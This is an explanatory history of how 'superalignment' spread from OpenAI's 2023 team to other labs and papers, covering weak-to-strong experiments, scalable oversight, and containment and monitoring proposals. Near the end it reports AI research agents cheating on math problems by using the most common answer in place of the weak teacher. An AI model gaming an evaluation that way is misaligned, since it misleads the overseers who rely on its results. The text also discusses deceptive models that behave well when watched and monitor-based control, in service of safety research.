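# How the term "superalignment" spread beyond OpenAI, 2023–2025

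## What OpenAI meant by superalignment in 2023

Superalignment is a term in AI safety for the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people do what people intend. OpenAI introduced the term in July 2023, along with a research team of the same name. The team lasted less than a year, but the term stayed in use because researchers, other AI companies and Chinese laboratories adopted it, though not always with the same meaning. Even OpenAI had used it less consistently than its one-line definition suggests.

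Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend or, under other definitions, act by human values. In 2023 companies aligned their chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like it. The method works well. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in the summer of 2023 that people had preferred a small model trained this way to the untuned GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger.

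The method assumes that the person giving feedback can tell a good answer from a bad one. In Leike's example, a reviewer checking code catches some bugs and misses others, so the feedback penalises only the bugs that are caught. A model could learn from this to avoid all bugs or only those that people find, and the training data fit both lessons equally well. The difference hardly matters for short programs, but *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's call for research proposals from the end of that year, gives the example of a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer can tell whether a program like that is safe to run.

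Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains, so the assumption would fail for it in almost every domain. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike described a system vastly smarter than people that might also run much faster and work alongside many copies of itself.

### The announcement of 5 July 2023

Jan Leike wrote OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) with Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. They asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They would lead a new team and try to solve the core technical challenges in four years. They added in a footnote that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine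 learning and safety community.

Leike told Wiblin that the four-year deadline was a middle ground. Nobody could say how much time there was, and he wanted an ambitious deadline that the team might still meet. He gave Filan a rough schedule. After two years, the team should know which techniques to use on an automated researcher, and after three it should have mostly finished building one. It would spend the last year, to mid-2027, on aligning superintelligence itself.

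OpenAI also promised compute, the processing power that AI research runs on. It would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", an awkward phrase that readers interpreted differently. The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which blurs the distinction between the compute the company already had and the period for using it. Leike told Wiblin that the figure covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had on order. By his account, the 20% was a share of a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more chips. He also said the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. Sources later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount.

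Leike told Filan that OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two halves, "practical alignment" for the company's current models and "scalable alignment" for problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became popular, the practical work moved to many other teams. The scalable half in effect became superalignment, and Leike and his colleagues chose the new name to stress that they were trying to align superintelligence.

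OpenAI seems to have coined the word, at least for AI. Business Today (2023), reporting on an interview Sutskever gave to *MIT Technology Review*, credited his team with the name, and *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) also gives OpenAI as the source. A brief web search found no use before July 2023, but it could have missed one.

### The plan

OpenAI wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research, and run it with vast amounts of compute to work on aligning a superintelligence, rather than have people try to do that directly. Leike told Filan that the system would take over types of task one after another, rather than replace employees one at a time. Machines would eventually do 99% or 99.9% of the work, so the same number of people could get through a hundred or a thousand times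 as much research.

Training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of three pillars of the work under Leike before OpenAI used the name "superalignment", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The team had to find out how to make such a system trustworthy, and OpenAI set out three steps: train it, validate it, and stress-test the whole process.

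Training needs a feedback signal, even on work that people struggle to judge. The first source of that signal was scalable oversight, which Leike described to Filan as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. It relies on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. In the simplest version, one model writes a program and a second writes a critique of it. A person who would never have found a bug alone can confirm it once the critique points it out. People can then use the critiquing model to supervise a system on a harder task, and repeat the process.

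Leike had two methods in mind for measuring whether this worked. One is a randomised trial in which researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a good answer, show reviewers either the original or the copy, and see whether those with AI help catch the flaw more often than those without. The other compares two versions of the same base model, one trained to tell sound answers from flawed ones and one that writes critiques. If the first flags many flaws that the second never mentions, the critiques are leaving out problems the model can detect. Filan worried that this might only train models to find things that *look* like problems to people. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and one of the key things to figure out.

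Even good oversight has limits, so the team also planned to study generalization, meaning whether a model that learns from easy cases that people can supervise behaves as intended on hard cases that they can't. Leike told Wiblin about toy versions of this problem in which a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. The team's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used this set-up.

Validation has to stay separate from training, so that a model can't simply learn to pass the tests. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for what it called "problematic internals". Searching for the internals involves interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Leike's team had already used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, though he told Filan that the explanations were generally not very good. He thought interpretability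 was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, but that it would be crazy not to try it, given that researchers can read and change every value in the network.

The last step was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the checks caught them. The rest of the plan had to rule out a model that consistently deceives people and behaves well whenever anyone is looking, and the team wanted to learn how hard it is to produce one that passes the checks. The hidden goal would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a computer command that does nothing. Leike compared this test to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand.

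### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the announcement line by line in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. He gave the statement of the problem an A+ but thought the plan was unlikely to work. He argued that an AI capable of human-level alignment research is already a general intelligence and could do research on making AI more powerful just as well. OpenAI would therefore have to align a dangerous system before that system could help with alignment. He also expected errors to accumulate, as in a game of telephone, if people align system B, B aligns C, and C aligns D, with the weaker party at a disadvantage at every stage. Tests on deliberately misaligned models did not reassure him much, since they cover only the kinds of misalignment that somebody thought to train.

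A long, unsigned reply in the comments under the post is almost certainly Leike's, since the writer speaks for the team and Mowshowitz's later roundup *AI #21* has an item on Leike's "excellent" response. Leike wrote that the team was not trying to teach AI to do machine learning research. Others would build that ability anyway, and his job was to have a way of making such a system trustworthy when it came. He compared the plan to writing the first compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Programmers write only a minimal compiler directly in machine code, then use it to build the next. As for the telephone game, if B finds a better technique and people use it on C, people are still the ones aligning C, and B's flaws need not carry over.

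That answer works if people can judge B's technique on its merits. Leike did not assume they can, and warned in the same comment that an AI could gain undue power by doing research in bad faith. Much of the disagreement is about his premise that checking alignment research is easier than doing it. Mowshowitz had argued against this premise in his post, saying that even if checking is easy 99% of the time, a deceptive system will do its damage in the remaining 1%. This seems the stronger objection to the plan as OpenAI published it, although Leike's proposed experiments were meant to address it. Neither had data that could settle the matter in July 2023.

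### A loose word from the start

In his reply, Leike also narrowed the task, writing that people only needed to align something about as smart as themselves, not something much smarter. When Wiblin asked about systems vastly smarter than humans, Leike said that he had no answer, that he didn't think anyone did, and that this was not the problem people fundamentally had to solve. The easier problem, he said, was "how do you align GPT-N+1?", meaning the next model. Each aligned generation would then help align the one after it.

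Yet when Filan asked whether the four-year goal stopped at the automated researcher, Leike said it did not, because the researcher was a means to aligning superintelligence. The two statements are compatible, since people would build the automated researcher and it would do most of the remaining work. But someone borrowing the term could quote Leike in support of using it for either the problem of aligning hypothetical minds far beyond ours or the problem of aligning next year's model.

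People also used the word for different things. In the text of the July announcement, "Superalignment" is the team and the problem is always "superintelligence alignment". Only the title conflates the two. Within weeks Filan was talking about "solving superalignment" and Wiblin about the "Superalignment project", so the word now covered a team, a problem and a research programme. The stated aim also changed slightly. OpenAI had written of human *intent*, while Leike told Filan that the job was to align one AI system "to one set of human values", leaving others to decide which values and how to draw them from society.

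Some people suspected the label might not mean much. Jeffrey Ladish, in an exchange Mowshowitz reprinted, saw the promise of compute as a strong signal, but said it would not be a costly one if OpenAI was "just labeling it that" and really working on RLHF. Oliver Habryka expected the team's output to look useful for products almost immediately. Leike replied that some of it, such as scalable oversight, would look useful, but that most of it, including the interpretability work, probably wouldn't.

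### The Fast Grants

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for superalignment research by people outside the company, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, announced the programme on 14 December, according to his site, For Our Posterity. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it especially wanted people who were new to the field.

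The first grant topics came from the July plan: weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability (with an AI lie detector as one possible use) and scalable oversight. A longer list followed, including honesty, adversarial robustness, tests and testbeds, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A researcher could work on most of these with the chatbots of 2023 without addressing superintelligence. On the application page, OpenAI described the grants as support for "AGI alignment", although in July it had said it was focusing on superintelligence rather than AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at a human level) to stress a much higher level of capability.

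University research offices circulated OpenAI's call for grant applications before the deadline of 18 February 2024. Northwestern University included it in its funding notices and explained it with the example of a million lines of unreadable code. The University of Nairobi reproduced OpenAI's terms under a heading that spelled the term as two words, "Super alignment".

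## How research papers took up the word

In December 2023, the month of the Fast Grants, OpenAI also published an experiment that outside researchers could copy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and eleven colleagues at the company, including Leike and Sutskever, used "superalignment" as shorthand for the technical challenge of aligning superhuman models. The paper put this challenge as a question: "how can weak supervisors control models much smarter than them?" The July plan had been wider, including an automated researcher and a search for hidden misbehaviour, but a university lab could start work on this question straight away.

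### The experiment

Nobody had a superhuman model to practise on, so Burns and his colleagues let a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the small model (train it further) on correct answers, then have it label a fresh set of examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Fine-tune the large model on those labels. This model is the student.
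3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

A student that simply imitated its teacher would copy the mistakes too and score no better. The team hoped for more because a large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, and the teacher only has to draw that out. They measured success as performance gap recovered (PGR):

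PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 72%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's errors. Calculating PGR requires an answer key, which won't exist for tasks that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and used the key only to train the teacher and the model that sets the ceiling, and to find out which methods work.

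The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They tested language skills on 22 standard datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, and turned every question into a two-way choice. On these tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

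Results were worst in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task was the closest to how companies align their chatbots, because RLHF depends on it. The team concluded that unmodified RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They tried several remedies, but none worked in every setting. The best one for language tasks was a "confidence loss", an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for giving confident answers even when they differ from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by only about 10 to 20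 percentage points.

The remedy for chess was bootstrapping, in which the smallest model teaches a somewhat larger one, which teaches a larger one still. This tested Mowshowitz's telephone game on a small scale. Bootstrapping worked better in chess than having the smallest model teach the largest directly, but it brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. The experiment also did not include a deceptive model, the case that worried Mowshowitz.

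Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up is probably easier than the real problem in two ways. First, a superhuman model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it might learn to repeat its supervisors' mistakes. GPT-4 had no such practice at imitating small models, and larger students in fact gave the same wrong answers as their teachers less often than smaller students did. Second, GPT-4 had probably read something like the test questions, with human answers, during pretraining, whereas nobody will have written down superhuman answers for a future model to read. As a partial check, the team had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and the newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

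### Titles and abstracts, 2023 to 2025

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models*, also from December 2023, was an early use of the term outside OpenAI and did not draw on the experiment. Its short section headed "Super Alignment" repeats OpenAI's case against relying on RLHF and OpenAI's proposal for an automated researcher.

The experiment spread for practical reasons. It works with any pair of models and any task that has an answer key, it needs no human participants, and OpenAI published the code. PGR also measures only accuracy and is calculated the same way for safety judgements and chess moves, so researchers could apply the experiment, and the word "superalignment", to tasks with little bearing on safety.

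In February 2024, Guo, Chen and colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and the University of Sydney applied the term to image models in *Vision Superalignment*. Their abstract defines superalignment as evaluating and optimizing the near-superhuman abilities of models, and their introduction adds the aim of getting such models to learn as much as possible from human input. This definition leaves out human intent. It also covers existing models, because the researchers counted image classifiers as superhuman from 2015, when the best ones overtook people on a large standard test.

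They had small classifiers teach larger ones, using a version of OpenAI's confidence loss that sets the balance between the teacher's labels and the student's own predictions separately for each picture. One test used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories. A student trained by a teacher with 66.85% accuracy reached 74.67%, compared with 80.43% when it was trained on the true labels. The student therefore recovered 58% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.58. The other four teacher-student pairs had PGRs between 0.72 and 0.89. The new loss beat OpenAI's by less than half a percentage point in every case.

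Guo and colleagues also highlighted students that outperformed models trained on the full set of true labels. On CIFAR-100, those students had seen the true labels as well as the teacher's, and they gained between half a point and two points. The method may be useful for training classifiers, but it isn't weak supervision, because it includes all the correct answers.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (May 2024) is closer to OpenAI's concern. It defines the superalignment problem as aligning superhuman AI when human experts can give only relatively weak guidance. The experiments used models such as Llama-7B to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini a new persona, better mathematical reasoning and a way of explaining things. Plain fine-tuning did badly because the student copied its teacher's mistakes and the teacher's accuracy limited its own. In OpenAI's experiments,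 students trained with the same method had consistently beaten their teachers, but mostly on two-way choices, so those results may not carry over to tasks in which a model has to write something.

A month later, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), from Renmin University of China and Tencent's WeChat division, published *Super(ficial)-alignment*. They used "superalignment" for the situation "where humans act as weak supervisors for superhuman models". In their experiments, weak models taught stronger ones, as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, to be harmless while a second training goal conflicted with that aim. They warned that a stronger model can look well aligned in areas its supervisor knows about and still behave in misaligned ways in areas the supervisor doesn't.

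Other researchers tried to improve the weak teacher. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two extra models argue for and against a proposed answer to a science question. After several rounds, the weak teacher reads their final arguments and labels the answer right or wrong, and the student learns from that label. A later survey described debate as having only limited success in this study, which used small models.

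In January 2025, Lang, Huang and Li of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab returned to combining scalable oversight with weak-to-strong generalization in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, whose title gives a more hopeful answer. They treated the two approaches as complementary ways to address one problem, that people will only be able to supervise superhuman models weakly. OpenAI had described the problem in almost the same words, but the paper's title does not use "superalignment", and its abstract refers to supervising "superhuman models".

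By July 2025 researchers were quoting PGR in abstracts as a familiar measure. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported a PGR of up to 100% on some models, using a method meant to keep strong students from learning their teachers' wrong labels. They distinguished superalignment, the problem of aligning models on tasks beyond human evaluation, from weak-to-strong generalization, a way of addressing it.

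### Microsoft Research Asia's definitions

In December 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia, Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea and two other universities published *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024), a survey meant to cover a whole field under the name "superalignment". It defines superalignment as "the process of supervising, controlling, and governing artificial superintelligence systems". The wording comes from *What is superalignment?*, an explainer for general readers by Jonker and McGrath on IBM's website. Three months later, the group published a position paper that used a longer version of this sentence, ending in "human values and goals", and attributed it to OpenAI, although OpenAI's question had been about human intent.

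The survey gives superalignment two goals. "Supervision" means supplying training signals good enough to make the system more useful, and "governance", which here doesn't refer to laws or institutions, means keeping its behaviour harmless and in line with human values. Kim and colleagues are less clear about how the term relates to scalable oversight. In the introduction they derive scalable oversight from superalignment, but a few pages later they reverse the order. The later version fits the dates, since the definition of scalable oversight they quote is from 2016.

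The survey sorts the research into four methods: weak-to-strong generalization, debate, RLHF with feedback from an AI system instead of humans, and sandwiching. Sandwiching uses a model that is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model, and experts then judge the result. In the survey's example, a person working with the model scored 78.0, compared with 66.0 for the person alone and 65.6 for the model alone.

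Kim and colleagues were fairly critical of the weak-to-strong papers. OpenAI's results varied widely between tasks and were sensitive to training settings. In *Vision Superalignment*, both teacher and student had trained on the original dataset, so it was difficult to credit the improvement to weak supervision.

The Fast Grants do not seem to have paid for the survey, whose acknowledgements list South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and Microsoft Research Asia. Burns and his colleagues thank no funder, as one would expect of company staff. Two papers are too few to tell whether OpenAI's money helped spread the term.

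The position paper is more ambitious. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, split alignment into competence, or doing what one is told, and conformity, or doing what one ought to do. A single ideal score, the utility U, covers both. In ordinary alignment an AI system A is aligned with a human H when their scores are nearly equal:

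|U(A) − U(H)| < ε

Here ε is some small number. This can't work for a superintelligence, whose score ought to be far above any person's. So the position paper separates capability, which is what a model achieves as measured by U, from capacity, C, which is the knowledge and skill it has absorbed. For a model whose capacity far exceeds that of any human, superalignment means making the following quantity as small as possible without changing C(A):

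|D_U[U(A), U(H)] − D_C[C(A), C(H)]|

D_U is the distance between the model and people in capability, and D_C is the distance in capacity. Under this definition, a model that knows far more than any person should also behave better than any person by a matching margin. Today's chatbots already show such a gap, because they can recognise harmful content and still produce it. The group called this the first formal definition of superalignment, although Tsinghua University's *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* had aimed to give one in December.

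They argue for starting now because competence without conformity is dangerous. A system trained only to be capable could turn on people once it was strong enough to pursue its own goals, and by then people might be unable to intervene. They therefore propose that training alternate between competence and conformity, well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Kim and colleagues rely on two premises to answer those who think the task is impossible. The first is that larger models and more data will produce superhuman capacity, and the second is that a moderate gap between capacity and capability can close without perfect supervision. The second premise is more doubtful. OpenAI's language results support it, but the 10% recovery in reward modelling counts against it. Kim and colleagues' own test of debate also gave mixed results. One model defended the right answer, another defended a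 wrong one, and a third judged between them. The judge was right 62.19% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo filled all three roles, 67.47% when the stronger GPT-4o defended the right answer, and 60.31% when GPT-4o defended the wrong one.

The position paper mainly adds competence to OpenAI's idea. Leike had left the growth of AI's abilities to others. Kim and colleagues made that growth part of the goal, and presented superalignment as a way to build superintelligence as well as a safeguard against it. Read literally, their definition would let a company make progress on superalignment by improving its model's mathematics. The formula does little to prevent this reading, because it combines competence and conformity into a single score, where a gain in competence can hide a loss of conformity. Kim and colleagues had to split U in two again to describe the danger they were worried about.

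### Whether the word narrowed

Research papers differed in how closely they identified "superalignment" with a set-up in which a weak model teaches a strong one. *Vision Superalignment* comes closest, using the word almost entirely for weak-to-strong training. *Super(ficial)-alignment* defines the word only in terms of weak supervision, but the supervisors in its definition are people, and the small models are stand-ins for them. The May 2024 paper on transfer learning and a later revision of *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, both explicitly treat the experiment as an analogy.

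Other papers use the word differently. *A Moral Imperative* (March 2024) uses superalignment to mean aligning superintelligent language models with human values, which is difficult because values shift over time and large models are hard to retrain. The Microsoft survey lists weak-to-strong generalization as one of four methods, and the Tsinghua paper lists it as one of three research problems. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) is the furthest from the weak-to-strong experiment, as it describes humans and AI systems adapting to each other's values.

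So the scope of the experiments narrowed much more than the meaning of the word did. Papers that used the weak-to-strong set-up tended to define superalignment as the supervision of strong models by weak supervisors, which covers only the part of OpenAI's 2023 plan that an outsider could test with few resources. But researchers could also refer to the set-up by its own name, without using the broader word. The reference list of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes many follow-up studies, on topics from spurious correlations to trustworthiness. Most of them have "weak-to-strong" in the title but not "superalignment".

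## Other AI companies and former OpenAI staff after May 2024

OpenAI closed its superalignment team in May 2024, before most of these papers came out. Sutskever left the company that month, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other work in the company.

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. A few days later, Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said OpenAI never allocated the promised share. The team received far less, under a budget the company reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for more chips.

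According to one of these sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. In that last case, OpenAI could have been far below 20% in May 2024 without yet breaking its promise. Leike had also said in 2023 that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted. But Leike, who was in a good position to know how much compute OpenAI was using on the problem, complained of a shortage.

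Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another said the shortages had existed from the start.

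OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, wrote of the need to "keep elevating our safety work", and called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was building and away from theoretical work on making future ones safe, which OpenAI had set up the superalignment team to do.

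### Leike at Anthropic

At the end of May, Leike joined Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. News outlets quoted his post on X saying he wanted to "continue the superalignment mission". Data Phoenix, a newsletter, reported that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, and remarked that the team sounded much like his old one. All three topics come from the 2023 plan. Interpretability is not on the list, but Anthropic already had an interpretability team under Chris Olah.

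Leike continued to use the word and pursue much of the programme after leaving OpenAI. He has since described his aim differently, as solving "the hard problem of alignment", which is how to train AI systems to follow human intent on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate directly. Like OpenAI's definition of superalignment, this refers to human intent, but it is based on how hard the tasks are to evaluate rather than on systems being "much smarter than humans", so it already applies to some existing systems.

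### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had announced the Fast Grants, released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024. He argued that AGI was close. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) wrote that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner described the core technical problem as "how do we control AI systems (much) smarter than us?"

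OpenAI had asked how to make such systems follow human intent. Aschenbrenner preferred to talk about control, and described alignment as adding "side-constraints" such as not lying and not breaking the law. He imagined a company training a model by trial and error to run a business and make money. The model might learn to commit fraud because fraud can be profitable. If people couldn't follow what it was doing, they couldn't penalise the fraud. He treated the choice of an AI's values as an important but separate question, much as Leike had.

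He worried most about how fast AI might improve. He thought that once AI systems could do AI research, they might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Methods that worked at the start of that year would fail by the end, and people would have little time to correct them between one generation of AI systems and the next. The first serious failure might already be a catastrophe.

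His plan, which he called "muddling through", has two stages. In the first, people align systems that are somewhat smarter than themselves, using several partial methods:

- Checking work is easier than producing it, so experts will catch a good deal of bad behaviour unaided. He noted, though, that GPT-3 could not reliably have caught GPT-4 misbehaving.
- Scalable oversight helps when there is simply too much to check, as with a million lines of code. He expected less from it when a model has ideas its supervisors can't grasp, as if it had invented quantum physics and they knew only Newton's.
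- Generalization might help even then. Training a chatbot with human feedback in English also tends to improve its behaviour in French, and honesty learned on easy questions might carry over to hard ones in the same way.
- Interpretability could provide a lie detector. He considered a complete account of how a large network works too ambitious to rely on.

In the second stage, millions of copies of the aligned system do the research needed to align its successors. This is OpenAI's automated researcher on a much larger scale. Leike had said in 2023 that people only needed to align something about as smart as themselves. Aschenbrenner argued that this wouldn't be enough because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a system matches human researchers at its weakest research skill, it will be superhuman at many others, such as coding and mathematics. If he is right, people have to solve part of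 the superhuman problem themselves before they can hand any of it over to AI.

He also asked whether anyone could trust the automated researchers, which had been Mowshowitz's objection to the original plan. He answered that people would need much better ways of measuring alignment, and admitted that the science of doing so was at a very early stage. His stated optimism therefore depended on work that hardly anyone had done.

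Partly for this reason, he added precautions he called "superdefense", in case alignment fails. They include keeping the system on computers with no outside connection, using trusted weaker models to monitor it, and removing biology and chemistry from its training data. OpenAI's 2023 plan had not included containment. Aschenbrenner also wanted AI companies to be ready to commit a large fraction of their compute to automated alignment research when the time came. He wrote that no company had yet shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

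### Sutskever's new company

On 19 June 2024 Sutskever announced a company called Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Fortune (2024) quoted them as saying that the name was also their mission and "entire product road map".

The founding statement on Safe Superintelligence's website does not contain the word "superalignment". The founders used "aligned" once, to describe their team, investors and business model. They called building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the time, and planned to increase AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while always keeping safety ahead of capabilities.

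Sutskever's new company planned to advance safety and capabilities "in tandem", whereas the superalignment team he had led at OpenAI left capabilities to others. The company's approach is closer to the one in the position paper from Microsoft Research Asia. The founders did not define "safe" or describe any method, and they did not mention an automated researcher or weak supervision. Sutskever clearly kept the goal of a superintelligence that does no harm, but the founders' statement is too short to show whether he kept any of the 2023 programme.

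### Companies that had no part in the team

IBM's explainer is probably the broadest use of the word by a large company. Jonker and McGrath wrote it after OpenAI had closed the team, and their definition, which the Microsoft survey borrowed, includes "governing" superintelligent systems as well as controlling them. The risks they expected without superalignment include criminals using AI for financial hacking, industries adopting AI before laws exist to deal with it, and people depending on AI so heavily that they lose some of their ability to think and make decisions. Most of this falls outside OpenAI's question, because an AI that does exactly what its user intends can still help a criminal or leave people dependent on it. IBM advertises its AI governance software at the foot of the page, which may partly explain the choice of "governing".

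The methods in the explainer are nevertheless OpenAI's: scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Jonker and McGrath described the last as using superhuman systems that are already aligned, whereas OpenAI had wanted an automated researcher of roughly human level. In their version, automated research comes later, after the first superhuman system has been aligned by some other means. They illustrated the method with a quotation from Aschenbrenner, so the change may well have come from him.

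Meta's researchers adopted the word between two related papers published in 2024. In January, Yuan, Pang and colleagues argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that superhuman AI would need "superhuman feedback", and they trained a model on the scores it gave its own answers. Six months later, the follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, called the same concern "the so-called 'Super Alignment' challenge" and cited OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment. The researchers, from Meta and two American universities, described the challenge as steering or controlling AI whose actions people cannot judge.

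In their method, one model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each out of five, and then compares pairs of its own judgements to pick the more accurate one. The high- and low-scoring answers become training data for writing, and the compared judgements become training data for judging. The first version of the method lacked the comparison step. After four rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the training in judging, it reached only 35.5%.

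This improves a small chatbot but has little to do with controlling a superintelligence. A GPT-4 model picked the winning answers, mostly to everyday requests. The method also departs from OpenAI's plan, in which AI was to help people evaluate difficult work. A model that grades its own answers and then its own grading needs no further human feedback, so nothing in the loop corrects it if it misunderstands what people want.

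Google DeepMind worked on much of the same problem under another name. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) uses neither "superalignment" nor "super alignment" in its abstract or introduction. It uses the term "amplified oversight" instead. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, explained that this is another name for scalable oversight. Under amplified oversight, the feedback on an AI's output should be as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect.

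Their main example was debate. A person can't check a contract of several thousand pages, but can judge a few lines once a second AI has pointed out a flaw in them. This works only if exposing a lie is easier than getting away with one, and Shah and colleagues said researchers did not yet know whether that is true. The experiments they reviewed had mixed results. In one, training models to debate raised a judge's accuracy by about 4%. In another, debate did no better than asking the judge directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. They classed weak-to-strong generalization separately, as a way of coping with flawed feedback rather than improving it, and noted that nobody had a good theory of when it would work.

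Google DeepMind also had a different target. Shah and colleagues planned for AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left the new risks of superintelligence for later. They expected abilities to grow without large sudden jumps, so a safety plan would only need to cover the next several increases in scale, an idea that resembles Leike's remark about aligning GPT-N+1. But they rejected his main strategy, because they thought automation should speed up alignment research where feasible without being the primary aim. They cited a 2022 OpenAI post, written before the word "superalignment" was in use, as an example of the opposite view.

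### Automated researchers in 2026

In 2023 Leike expected his team to mostly finish building an automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. Anthropic published two studies of such systems in 2026. In one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine AI agents OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment as a research problem. The paper refers to "the ultimate superalignment problem", in which people supervise models much smarter than themselves, so the term was still in use at Anthropic.

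The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, proposed methods, tested them and shared their results. They had to train a model to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. On this kind of task, OpenAI had usually recovered about 10% of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated on mathematics problems by relying on the most common answer, which was often correct, instead of using the weak teacher. The researchers could catch this because the experiment has an answer key.

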